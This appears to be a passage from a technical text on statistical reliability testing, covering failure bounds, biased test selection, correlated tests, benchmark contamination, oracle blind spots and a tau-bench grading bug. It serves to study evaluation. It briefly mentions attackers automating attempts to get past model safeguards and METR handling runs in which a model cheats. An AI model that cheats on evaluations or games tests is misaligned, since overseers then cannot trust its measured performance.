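### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) describes random demands, but someone who wants a model to produce forbidden content looks for demands that make it fail. Suppose one in 100,000 varied requests gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker who automates 100,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse or publish the successful request. A request that almost nobody would have sent by chance may become common, and no earlier sample of traffic could have shown how common it would be.

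Dong and colleagues' results show how differently a classifier can perform on random and deliberately chosen inputs. For one MNIST digit, they estimated that the classifier would misclassify about six in 10^19 random alterations of the image within a distance of 0.3. Random testing would almost certainly never find one of these, but DeepFool, a program that calculates which changes will cause errors, found a misclassified image just outside that region, at a distance of 0.315.

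Past traffic contains ordinary misuse, and the forecasts for disallowed content show that developers can predict its rate to some extent. Those forecasts hold only while people keep misusing the model in much the same ways. Attackers change their methods when a developer blocks the old ones, and prompts that defeated earlier models only show methods the developer already knows.

For deliberate attacks, testers can report how many attempts a team with stated skills and access needed to find a failure. This count helps compare safeguards, but it measures one team's effort. Converting it into a failure probability would require knowing who will attack the system, how often and by what method.

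## How can the selection of tests bias the result?

Testers can draw demands from the right distribution and still report an unrepresentative sample of the results. They may throw out some runs, repeat a campaign until the system passes, or publish only the best of several scores. Correcting the operational profile doesn't remove any of these biases.

### Discarded runs

Suppose testers run 4,600 tests, see three failures, and blame all three on the test harness. They report no failures, and the usual formula gives a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence. If the failures were real, the correct bound is about 0.0022. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated that a system with three failures needs 10,041 tests in total to support a bound of 0.001. With only 4,600 tests, the bound is 10,041/4,600 times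 as high. If the testers had discarded just one real failure, the correct bound would still be 0.0014 rather than 0.001.

Discarding a test run doesn't bias the failure rate if the reason is unrelated to the result. For example, power cuts that interrupt every tenth test only make the sample smaller. But testers usually examine failures much more closely than passes. If half of all runs have some oddity in their logs, testers who check the logs only after a failure can discard half the failures and keep every pass. The reported failure rate is then about half the true rate.

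A fair rule for rejecting tests applies to passes as well as failures. If the recording delay at Idaho was a reason to reject test RF_316, it was also a reason to reject every pass in the same batch. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, faces a similar decision about runs in which a model cheats.

### Repeating the test until the system passes

A system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 has about a 1% chance of passing 4,602 tests in a row. If its supplier makes 100 fresh attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The supplier can then present a genuine record of 4,602 random tests without a failure.

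The full test history would reveal what the supplier had done. If each attempt stops at its first failure, getting a clean run takes about 99,000 tests and 99 failures on average, which gives an estimated pfd of almost exactly 0.001.

Littlewood and Wright note that a supplier who keeps trying will eventually succeed, whatever the true pfd. In practice, the danger is greatest for systems that narrowly miss the target. A system with a pfd of 0.002 passes only about one attempt in 10,000.

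### How many more tests after a repair?

Restarting a test after a failure can also be honest, because regulators of safety-critical systems usually insist that engineers fix any known fault. Littlewood and Wright met this problem in the assessment of a reactor protection system, whose operator had volunteered to show a pfd below 0.001 with 5,000 simulated demands. The question was whether, if the system failed one demand, the repaired version should only have to pass the same test again.

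That proposal ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor work or an unusually difficult problem, although it looks strict because it gives no credit for earlier passes. Littlewood and Wright instead start from a flat prior and keep a running total of tests and failures. The table gives the total number of tests needed under two versions of the requirement.

| Failures so far | Total tests for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 | Total tests for an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands |
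|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

Under the 99% requirement, a system that fails on its 1,000th test must pass another 5,635 after the repair, while one that fails on its 4,602nd must pass only 2,033 more. The new run is longer than the original whenever the failure comes before the 2,033rd test.

Littlewood and Wright prefer the requirement in the last column, because an operator wants to know how likely the system is to get through its future demands. After j failures in N tests, the chance of no failure in the next m demands is roughly

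[N / (N + m)]^(j + 1).

Each failure adds one to the exponent, so N must grow almost in proportion to j + 1. Even a failure on the 4,602nd test now requires 5,079 more passes, so the repaired system always needs a longer run than the original.

The order of the tests can also bias the result. The reactor's testers found it convenient to run all the demands of one kind together, such as all the pipe breaks. If they stopped at the first failure, their sample might be nearly all pipe breaks. Littlewood and Wright therefore have them finish all 4,602 tests before consulting the table.

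The 99% in the table is a Bayesian probability. In the classical sense of confidence, every extra opportunity to pass raises the chance of accepting a system that isn't reliable enough. If the repairs leave the pfd at 0.001, the system has about a 2.4% chance of passing by the time the rule has allowed three failures. Four attempts at the original test would give it a 3.9% chance. The rule also assumes that no repair makes the system worse, which Littlewood and Wright admit is not conservative enough.

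### Tests that are not independent

Many near-copies of one test can make the evidence look stronger than it is, even when every result is reported. Failures may also cluster because one error corrupts the program's memory, or because an automated car enters a stretch of bad weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe clustering with one extra number, r, the chance that the system fails again on the test after a failure. If r equals the pfd, q, the tests are independent. If r is larger, the tests are *positively correlated*, and failures tend to come in bursts. The chance of passing all n tests is

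(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − r)q/(1 − q)]^(n − 1).

Suppose q is 0.001 and r is 0.9, so an average burst lasts ten tests. The system has a 63% chance of passing 4,602 tests, compared with 1% if the tests were independent. The testers need about ten times as many tests to get the same evidence.

If r is 1, every test has the same result and n drops out of the formula. A system with a pfd just above 0.0001 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether the testers run ten or ten million.

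Assessors rarely know r. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore extends conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Zhao, Robu and colleagues used for test miles, to correlated tests. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% sure that the pfd is at most 0.00001 and wants to show that it is below 0.0001. The table applies their worst case to an assessor who also sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% sure that the system has no faults.

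| Passes without a failure | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% suspicion | Confidence with a 5% suspicion and a possibly fault-free system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.07% | 94% |

For the suspicious assessor in the third column, further passes stop strengthening the case for reliability after about 36,000 tests. A system with a pfd of 0.00001 has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests but almost no chance of passing a million. A worse system whose tests are perfectly correlated is as likely to pass a million as it is to pass ten. A longer record without failures therefore increasingly suggests that the tests can't reveal failures.

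Salako and Zhao prove that any suspicion of positive correlation eventually drives this worst-case confidence to zero unless the system might be fault-free. If it might be, confidence levels off at about θ/(θ + s), where θ is the prior belief that the system has no faults and s is the suspicion of positive correlation, because a fault-free system would pass any number of tests. With θ at 75%, an assessor can reach 99% confidence only if the initial suspicion is below about 0.8%.

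The effect on a bound can be enormous. For 100,000 passes by a system that can't be fault-free, Salako and Zhao give a 99% bound of 0.000047 if the tests are independent and 0.1 with a suspicion of only 0.35%. (They call this four orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 2,100.)

A few failures can help, because a failure followed by a pass rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty as more tests pass, provided the assessor's initial suspicion isn't too strong. But each failure greatly increases the number of tests required.

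These results describe the worst case, in which an assessor who suspects some correlation can't rule out perfect correlation. Engineering evidence can often rule it out, for example by showing that the system resets completely between tests. Once confidence has levelled off, that evidence increases it more than another 100,000 passed tests would.

### Test items in the training data

A language model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, a problem known as *contamination*. It can then pass by remembering the answers. Suppose a model passes 3,000 test items, but 2,000 of them were in its training data. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it handles new requests, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for new requests is 0.003 instead of 0.001.

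Sampling the benchmark at random doesn't solve contamination, because the sample contains about the same share of familiar items. Testers need private items, or items written after the training data ends. They should also check that the new items are as difficult as the old ones before attributing a lower score to contamination. Some familiarity may be realistic, since users often ask common questions, but a benchmark usually contains far more of it than real use does.

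### Reporting the best of several results

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking users to vote between pairs of answers. A company that can test several variants there privately can choose to publish only the highest-scoring one. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against the lower-rated model. The simulation also shows how a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that enters only once.

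Some of the 50 points could be a real improvement, because the variants may differ in quality. The rest is luck in the voting, which won't carry over to real use. The company could separate the two by collecting fresh votes on the chosen variant and publishing only that score.

Luck has the same effect on repeated tests of a single model. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests, and its supplier runs 20 evaluations of 500 random requests each. The best of the 20 will show a failure rate of about 7.5% on average. Pooling all 10,000 results would give a much better estimate.

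Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 60% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 99% of the time. That figure is useful if software can check the answers and pick the right one, but a user who takes the first answer will get a correct one 60% of the time.

### Choosing difficult tests on purpose

Testers can also deliberately favour difficult demands and correct for it afterwards. The simplest way is *stratified sampling*, in which they decide how many tests to run in each class of demand and then weight each class's results by its share of real use.

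Suppose 90% of the pharmacy's prescriptions are routine, and the program gets 0.1% of these wrong. The other 10% are unusual combinations, and it gets 20% of them wrong. The overall pfd is 0.0209. Testing 1,000 random prescriptions gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.0045. Testing 500 from each class reduces the standard error to 0.0022, which would take about 4,200 random prescriptions to match.

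Testers can go further and give every item its own chance of selection. If item i has probability sᵢ of being the next one chosen from N items, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, they estimate the failure rate from n tests as

(1/n) × Σ yᵢ / (N sᵢ).

The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* corrects for testers choosing some items more often than others. A failing item adds 1/(N sᵢ) when chosen, where N is the number of items and sᵢ is that item's chance of being chosen. Its average contribution is therefore 1/N, however much the testers favour it. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but the selection probabilities must be known. *DeepSample* (2024), a comparison of sampling methods for neural networks, warns that picking tests by rules of thumb doesn't guarantee an unbiased result.

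Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They had 10,000 images for each classifier and assumed that people could label only 200. Their method, DeepEST, targets images that the classifier is likely to get wrong because its confidence is low or the image is unlike its training data. The first image is chosen at random. Each later image has an 80% chance of being chosen using these clues and a 20% chance of being chosen at random. Because no image can be chosen twice, the estimator also adjusts for the images already chosen.

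The table compares plain random sampling with two versions of DeepEST, using results averaged over 30 repetitions. A relative precision of 2 means that random sampling would need roughly twice as many labels to be as precise as DeepEST.

| Classifier and images | Failures found at random | Failures found using confidence | Relative precision using confidence | Failures found using both clues | Relative precision using both clues |
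|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 0.81 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 0.63 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 0.63 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 0.14 | 24.9 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 0.30 | 108.7 | 0.69 |

Guerriero and colleagues report that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods. The version that uses confidence is in that range for three of the five classifiers, but for the two least accurate it finds fewer than three times as many failures as random sampling. Its estimates were also less precise than those from random sampling for all five. With only 30 repetitions, precision ratios between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance, but a ratio of 0.14 is too low for that.

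Using both clues gave clearly better estimates for three classifiers but found fewer failures. The combined version is therefore the better choice for measuring reliability, although it doesn't always reduce the number of labels needed. Developers who want failures to learn from would choose the confidence version.

### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

Crashes are so rare that testing can be shortened much more for cars. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that adding occasional dangerous manoeuvres to simulated traffic greatly reduced the required test miles. The other vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

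In a later paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues train a neural network to choose those moments. Most traffic situations carry no risk of a crash, so they train it only on the critical ones. This removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment.

The correction works as it does for images. Feng and colleagues weight each crash by the probability of its sequence of events in normal traffic divided by the probability of the same sequence in hostile traffic. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of hostile episodes and 0.000016% of normal ones, so each hostile-traffic crash had to count, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash.

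Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 hostile episodes to reach the same precision as about 190 million normal ones, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. The reduction was similar in a simulated roundabout. They also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles, and they report reductions by factors of 1,000 to 100,000 across their experiments.

The corrected crash rate matched the rate in normal simulated traffic, which is good evidence against a large bias. But the rate in normal traffic comes from only about 37 crashes in 234 million episodes. Chance could shift it by about a third in either direction, so the comparison couldn't reveal a smaller bias. The evidence is weaker still for individual types of crash, because each type accounts for only some of the 37.

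### Failures the sampler never reaches

The correction fails if the sampler never tries some of the demands that cause failures, because those failures have no results to reweight. The estimate leaves them out however many tests the team runs. Feng and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained their network in a simpler way. The finished test underestimated the true crash rate, even though the simulated car had crashed more and more often during training, which looked like progress.

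A sampler that almost never tries such demands can be just as misleading, even though its estimate is unbiased. Suppose a car has a crash probability of 0.0002 per episode. Half of this comes from a situation that occurs in one in 10,000 episodes of normal traffic and always causes a crash. If the sampler picks that situation only once in ten million episodes, a campaign of 91,000 episodes has a 99% chance of missing it. If the campaign misses it, the estimate will be about 0.0001, half the true value.

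In the other 1% of campaigns, the situation comes up and its crash gets a weight of 1,000, which raises the estimate to about 0.011, or 55 times the true value. The average over many campaigns is correct, but a team runs only one. If that campaign misses the situation, its results will look consistent and its error range will be too narrow.

DeepEST's random choices limit this danger. If a fifth of the tests are drawn at random from real use, no result needs a weight above about five. But a failure that the sampler's clues don't point to can turn up only in that fifth, so finding it takes five times as many tests as ordinary random testing. If 3,000 tests all pass, the random fifth guarantees only an upper bound of 0.005 on the failure rate at 95% confidence, five times the usual 0.001.

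## What does an undetected failure do to the evidence?

When a test oracle misses a failure, the test is recorded as a success, and the usual formula counts it as evidence of reliability. False alarms are easier to deal with, because testers examine failures more closely than passes and can usually find the oracle's mistake. For this reason, Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, assume that false alarms never happen.

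Bertolino and Strigini define an oracle's *coverage* as the probability that it rejects a test it should reject. Full coverage is plausible when a person checks a few results. Thousands of tests need an automatic oracle, which can usually check only conditions that all correct answers and some wrong ones meet. In the pharmacy, a script could confirm that each warning names two drugs on the prescription, but it wouldn't detect a missing warning.

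### Failures missed at random

Suppose the oracle notices each failure with probability d, regardless of what kind of failure it is and of which others the oracle has missed. If the system's pfd is q, a random test produces a recorded failure with probability qd. The chance of N recorded passes is then (1 − qd)^N. Setting this equal to α and solving for q as before gives

q ≈ ln(1/α) / (N d).

Missing a tenth of the failures has the same effect on the bound as throwing away a tenth of the tests.

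| Failures noticed (d) | 99% bound after 4,602 passes | Passes needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0010 | About 4,600 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | About 5,100 |
| 50% | 0.0020 | About 9,200 |
| 10% | 0.010 | About 46,000 |

Testers can therefore make up for a mediocre oracle by running more tests if they know d, but they seldom know it. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that missed failures don't necessarily prevent testers from showing a very low failure probability. But testers can't always be as confident in that bound as they would like without very strong assumptions about detection, which the researchers thought unlikely to hold in practice.

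For example, suppose testers are 98% sure that the oracle detects at least half of all failures, and know nothing about how it performs otherwise. Running more tests can lower their bound on the failure rate as far as they like, but it can't raise their confidence in that bound much above 98%, because there is a 2% chance that the oracle detects fewer than half of all failures, and it might then detect none.

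Coverage matters in the same way when the claim is that a program has no faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini start with a prior probability p that the program is fault-free. They also need t, the chance that a random test exposes a faulty program, which is the coverage multiplied by the chance that the test makes a faulty program go wrong. After T passes, the probability that the program is fault-free is

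p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − t)^T].

Suppose the probability p that a program is fault-free is 10% before testing, and that a faulty program would fail once in 1,000 tests on average. With a perfect oracle, 3,000 passes raise the probability that the program is fault-free to 69%. With an oracle that detects only half the failures, the same 3,000 passes raise it to 33%.

### Blind spots

The calculation with d assumes that every failure has some chance of being noticed. That is reasonable for a tired pharmacist, who overlooks an error in one test but may spot the same kind of error in the next. But if a reference table omits an interaction between two drugs and the pharmacy program also misses it, the table will approve the wrong answer every time.

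Let w be the share of real demands on which the oracle can't recognise a failure. In the worst case, the system fails on all of them. Tests on the other demands can still limit the failures that the oracle would notice, so the bound becomes

pfd ≤ w + ln(1/α) / N.

If w is 1%, then 4,602 passes at 99% confidence support a bound of 0.011 instead of 0.001. Ten times as many tests would lower it only to 0.0101, and no number of tests could bring it below 0.01. The effect is the same as leaving that class out of the tests, except that the records appear to show the class has been tested and passed.

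An oracle that judges 99% of demands perfectly has a worst-case bound of 0.011, ten times the 0.0011 bound for an oracle that misses a tenth of all failures. Testers can therefore tell little from average accuracy about how far to trust a clean record, unless they also know whether the oracle's errors are scattered or concentrated in one kind of demand.

A blind spot usually comes from something the oracle and the system share. If the pharmacy program and the reference table use the same drug database, a gap in it both causes an error in the program and hides it. A programmer who misreads the specification may write a test that requires the wrong behaviour. A judging model trained on much the same text as the model it grades may share its misconceptions. In each case the oracle is least reliable where the system is likely to fail, so checking the oracle on answers the system gets right won't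 reveal the problem.

### Why more passes can lower confidence

Testers don't know whether their oracle has a blind spot, and a long record without failures can be a reason to suspect one. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is either good, with a pfd of 0.0001, or bad, with a pfd of 0.01, and that the assessor considers these equally likely. Whether the system is good or bad, there is a 5% chance that the oracle is blind and passes everything.

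With a working oracle, the good system passes N tests with probability 0.9999^N and the bad one with probability 0.99^N. With a blind oracle, both are certain to pass. The overall chances of N passes are therefore

good system: 0.95 × 0.9999^N + 0.05

bad system: 0.95 × 0.99^N + 0.05.

Because the two systems started out equally likely, the probability that the system is bad is the second number divided by the sum of the two. After 1,000 passes the numbers are 0.910 and 0.050, so the probability is 0.050/0.960, or 5.2%. The same calculation gives the chance that the oracle is blind.

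| Passes without a failure | Chance that the oracle is blind | Chance that the system is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 7% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 7.4% |
| 50,000 | 94% | 47% |

The first few hundred passes are strong evidence that the system is good, because a working oracle would probably have caught a bad one by then. The chance that the system is bad falls to its minimum of 5.1% after about 750 passes. Beyond that point, if the system is bad, the oracle is almost certainly blind, and further passes make a blind oracle more likely. Even the good system should fail about five times in 50,000 tests. With a working oracle, it would pass all of them less than 1% of the time.

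If the oracle is blind, the tests provide no evidence, and the assessor returns to the even odds they started with. That is why the values in the last column are half those in the middle column for long runs. Salako and Zhao's result for correlated tests has the same cause. In both cases, the assessor comes to suspect that the tests could not have shown a failure.

The testers should continue past 750 tests but check the oracle. If they stopped there, the oracle would be just as likely to be unable to detect failures, and they would have less evidence of the problem. As with correlated tests, one recorded failure in the 50,000 would be much better evidence for the system than none, here because it would prove that the oracle can detect failures. A bad system would have failed about 500 times, so the system would almost certainly be the good one.

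The reversal also depends on the good system being imperfect. If its pfd were zero, the chance that the system is bad would fall steadily towards 4.8%.

### Littlewood and Wright's network

Two researchers found such reversals in a more detailed model, which they had built to study something else. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, wanted to know how much confidence an assessor gains by adding a mathematical proof to the evidence from testing. The proof, or *verification*, is meant to show that the program does what its specification requires. They used a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached to each link. Theirs has six variables:

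- the system's true pfd;
- whether the specification is correct;
- whether the oracle is correct;
- whether the tests produced any failures;
- whether the verification succeeded;
- whether the assessor accepts the claim, here that the pfd is below 0.001.

The specification influences the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the oracle and the verification, so an error in it can make the system less reliable and also make testing and verification less likely to reveal the problem. The network assumes that the tests are independent and exactly match real use. It also assumes that a correct oracle makes no mistakes, that an incorrect oracle passes every test, and that every program passes verification against an incorrect specification. Littlewood and Wright chose the last two assumptions to be pessimistic.

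In one of their examples, an assessor begins 99.6% confident in the claim, but that confidence falls to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests. The assessor had expected a pfd of about 0.0004 if the specification was correct, so a working oracle should have recorded about seven failures. The absence of recorded failures raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%.

Confidence can fall below its starting point in this example because the assessor's doubts about the oracle and the specification are linked. An incorrect oracle is a sign of an incorrect specification, and the assessor believes a program built to an incorrect specification would fail on about a third of demands. In the invented model, by contrast, a blind oracle only cancels the evidence from the tests, so the chance of a bad system never rises above the original 50%.

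These beliefs are odd because the assessor is almost certain that the system is good, but expects it to be terrible if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright found the example by numerical search and take no position on whether real experts would hold such views. With the more ordinary values in their graphs, confidence falls only slightly at the end of a long run. In one of these cases, their formula puts the doubt at 6.2% after 4,602 passes and never above 6.5% however many more follow. The more practical finding in these cases is that doubt eventually stops falling, even with thousands of extra tests.

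They also proved that a run without failures can never reduce confidence that the system is perfect, because a perfect system passes every test whatever the state of the oracle.

### Adding a second line of argument

If more tests can't remove doubt about the oracle, a different kind of evidence might. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out the benefit with a simpler formula. Let α be the doubt that would remain after testing if all the assumptions were true, and let u be the probability that they are not all true. If the claim is assumed to be false whenever an assumption fails, the total doubt is at most

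α(1 − u) + u.

If the statistical doubt (α) and the doubt about the assumptions (u) are both 1%, the total doubt about the claim is 1.99%, nearly double what it would be if the assumptions were certain. More tests reduce α but can't bring the total below u.

In another of their examples, testing would give 90% confidence if its assumptions held, and a successful proof would give certainty if the specification were correct. The assessor has 10% doubt about each of these conditions, so testing alone gives 81% confidence and proof alone gives 90%. If the two doubts are independent, testing and proof together give 98.1%, because the proof covers most of the cases in which the oracle is wrong. If the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is, the combined confidence is 90%, and the tests add nothing to the proof.

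Littlewood and Wright's network shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the assessor has a 20% doubt about the specification, 4,602 tests pass, and the verification is infallible if the specification is correct. The doubt about the claim is then 0.022% if the oracle would be correct even when the specification was wrong, but 9.8%, about 450 times as much, if an incorrect specification always meant an incorrect oracle. The test records are identical in both situations, so the assessor has to find out where the oracle's criteria for a correct answer came from to know which applies.

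In their most encouraging example, testing and verification each leave a doubt of 12% but together leave 4.5%. The text gives the covariance between the correctness of the specification and the oracle as 0.075, which would mean that they tend to be right or wrong together. But the probabilities that produce 4.5% imply the opposite, because they make both wrong in 10% of cases, whereas independence would make it 17.5%. If the covariance is positive, as the text states, and everything else is unchanged, the combined doubt is about 9%, so the second line of argument still helps, but far less.

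A second argument can even do harm. The following confidence levels come from another of Littlewood and Wright's searches.

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 passes | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each piece of evidence is good news by itself, but adding the verification to the tests makes the doubt almost 90 times larger. In this example, few programs are perfect, and a faulty one has only about five chances in a million of passing verification against a correct specification. A pass is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct, so an incorrect specification, which lets everything pass, becomes a serious alternative explanation. The probability that the specification is incorrect rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the verification.

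Littlewood and Wright couldn't find a case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. In one case they found, 19,921 successful tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%. They concede that some beliefs in the harmful example look unrealistic, including near-certainty that the specification is correct.

Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula can't produce any of these reversals, because it keeps u at the value the assessor chose before testing. In the invented model, u is the 5% chance of a blind oracle, so the formula limits the doubt to about 5% after 50,000 passes, when the true figure is 47%. The formula works fairly well when the number of passes is about what the assessor expected, but after a surprisingly long run of passes the assessor has to update u too.

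### Planting known failures

The most direct way to test an oracle is to give it results that are known to be wrong. Testers could mix 300 incorrect answers into the pharmacy program's output and count how many the pharmacist rejects. If she rejects all 300, testers can be 95% confident, by the usual formula, that she notices at least 99% of failures like these.

If the bound on the pfd uses this result, the claims about the system and the oracle must both be true. With 99% confidence in the first and 95% in the second, the overall confidence could be as low as 94%. The testers could require 99.5% for each to restore 99% overall. They could then conclude from the 300 rejections that d is at least 0.982. For a bound of 0.001, they would need about 5,400 passes instead of 4,600, a modest increase for replacing an assumption about the oracle with a measurement.

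Planted failures are especially useful for ruling out the total blindness in the invented model. If the oracle rejects even one planted failure, it isn't completely blind. The chance that the system is bad after 1,000 passes then drops from 5.2% to 0.005%, and the reversal disappears.

The check can still miss a narrower blind spot. The planted failures have to resemble real ones in kind and frequency, the same condition that applies to the tests themselves. If the testers invent wrong answers by changing entries in the reference table, comparing answers with the table will catch them all, and the interactions missing from it will remain untested. The errors should come from another source, such as reports of real mistakes at other hospitals. A person checking the answers may also be more alert on a day with 300 errors than in a month with none.

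Testers can also plant faults in the program instead of errors in its answers. This checks both whether the tests trigger a fault and whether the oracle detects the resulting failure. Bertolino and Strigini think simple planted faults may represent real ones in small procedures, but they call the method untrustworthy for complex software. Real faults in such software often involve a mismatch between two modules or one module disturbing another's memory, and these are hard to imitate. Two faults can also mask each other, so that together they cause failures much less often than either would alone. Planting faults one at a time does not reveal this effect.

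The method is weakest for the programs that most need it, because a small and very good program may have no real faults on record to copy, while large, buggy systems have plenty. Faults that the developers found and fixed earlier are useful for checking the oracle, but they are by definition faults that somebody could detect.

### Watching the program's internal state

An oracle can also check a program's internal values. Developers often add *assertions*, which check that a value makes sense, such as that a patient's weight is positive. These can reveal an error even in a test whose final answer is right. If a program made ten detectable internal errors for every wrong answer, 460 tests without an internal error would support the same bound as 4,600 correct answers. Testers would need good evidence for that ratio, though, and assertions would miss a fault that leads directly from normal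 internal values to a wrong answer.

Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, conclude that better detection is always beneficial if it doesn't make the program more likely to fail. They were replying to advice to write software in which any fault is likely to cause a failure. Such faults are easier to find in testing, but any that remain are more dangerous. Assertions avoid this trade-off because they expose an error without turning it into a wrong answer. Removing the assertions before release changes the program, so Bertolino and Strigini suggest running both versions on the same inputs and investigating any difference.

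### Comparing different oracles

*Back-to-back testing* means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. Littlewood and Strigini include it among the automatic checks in their manual, where the second program is either written for the purpose or is the previous system. They also list timing limits, tests of whether a result is reasonable, and *reversal checks*, which work backwards from an output to see whether it leads to the original input. These checks have different weaknesses, so one may catch what another misses.

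When two oracles disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person can find out which. The overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose a pharmacist finds 20 real failures in an early version of the program, a checking program finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The checking program found 60% of the pharmacist's failures. If it also found 60% of the failures she missed, its 15 are 60% of the total, so the total is 25. The two lists contain 23 different failures, so about two are missing from both.

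This estimate is too low if the failures that one oracle misses are also hard for the other to detect. In the extreme case, a failure that neither oracle can recognise appears on neither list, so it doesn't affect the estimate. If both lists are empty, the comparison doesn't show whether the oracles are good or unable to detect failures, so it works best on planted failures or on early versions with real faults.

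Littlewood and Wright note that independence is extremely hard to achieve, as both theory and experiments on programs written by separate teams have shown. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a similar case from physics, in which physicists around the world checked one another's measurements of constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and still repeatedly overstated how accurate their values were.

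In the invented model, adding a second oracle that also has a 5% chance of being blind would reduce the chance that the system is bad after 1,000 passes from 5.2% to 0.3%, if the two oracles were independent. If the second oracle is blind in half of the cases where the first is, the chance is 2.7%. Adding a second pharmacist who looks up answers in the same database as the first could leave the chance at 5.2%.

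## How often are AI tests graded wrongly, and can this be corrected?

Audits of AI benchmarks have found grading errors ranging from a few wrong verdicts in a hundred to one test harness missing five out of six failures. The worst case involved tau-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records in a database. The grader passes an attempt, or *episode*, if the database ends in the right state and the agent's replies contain certain required text.

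### A grader that left the answer in the database

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced the error to this sequence:

1. The agent finishes, and the grading function records the state of the database.
2. To work out what the state should be, the function resets the database and carries out the reference solution in it.
3. It compares the two states and returns a correct verdict, but it never puts the agent's version back.
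4. Chen's test harness then grades the episode again. It finds the reference solution in the database and compares it with itself.

An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could therefore pass the database check. The benchmark's own runner uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again, so its scores are unaffected. Chen blames the benchmark for the unsafe side effect and the harness for the second reading.

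The error affected 4,320 episodes. Four agents had each attempted 30 shop tasks three times, with six models playing the customer in two languages. Chen couldn't rerun the episodes, because the company serving the models offers no fixed versions of them. But the harness had recorded every tool call, so Chen replayed the calls on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly. Episodes that run out of steps never reach the faulty code, and the replay gave the original verdict for all 137 of them.

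Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. All 1,244 changed verdicts went from pass to fail, so the harness had missed 83% of the 1,491 real failures. The second grading was a blind oracle for episodes that ended normally, because they passed the database check whatever the agent had done.

| Agent | Recorded success | Success after replay | Rank before | Rank after |
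|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

DeepSeek originally led by 0.3 percentage points, well within the range of chance. After the correction, it is clearly behind two of the Qwen models, though the gap between those two is too small to show which is better. The grading errors had raised all the agents' scores and hidden a real difference between them.

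### Testing the grader itself

Chen wrote eight checks for graders of this kind. Five concern the state of the database:

- Grading an episode doesn't change the state.
- Grading it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
- The order in which the harness grades episodes doesn't affect the verdicts.
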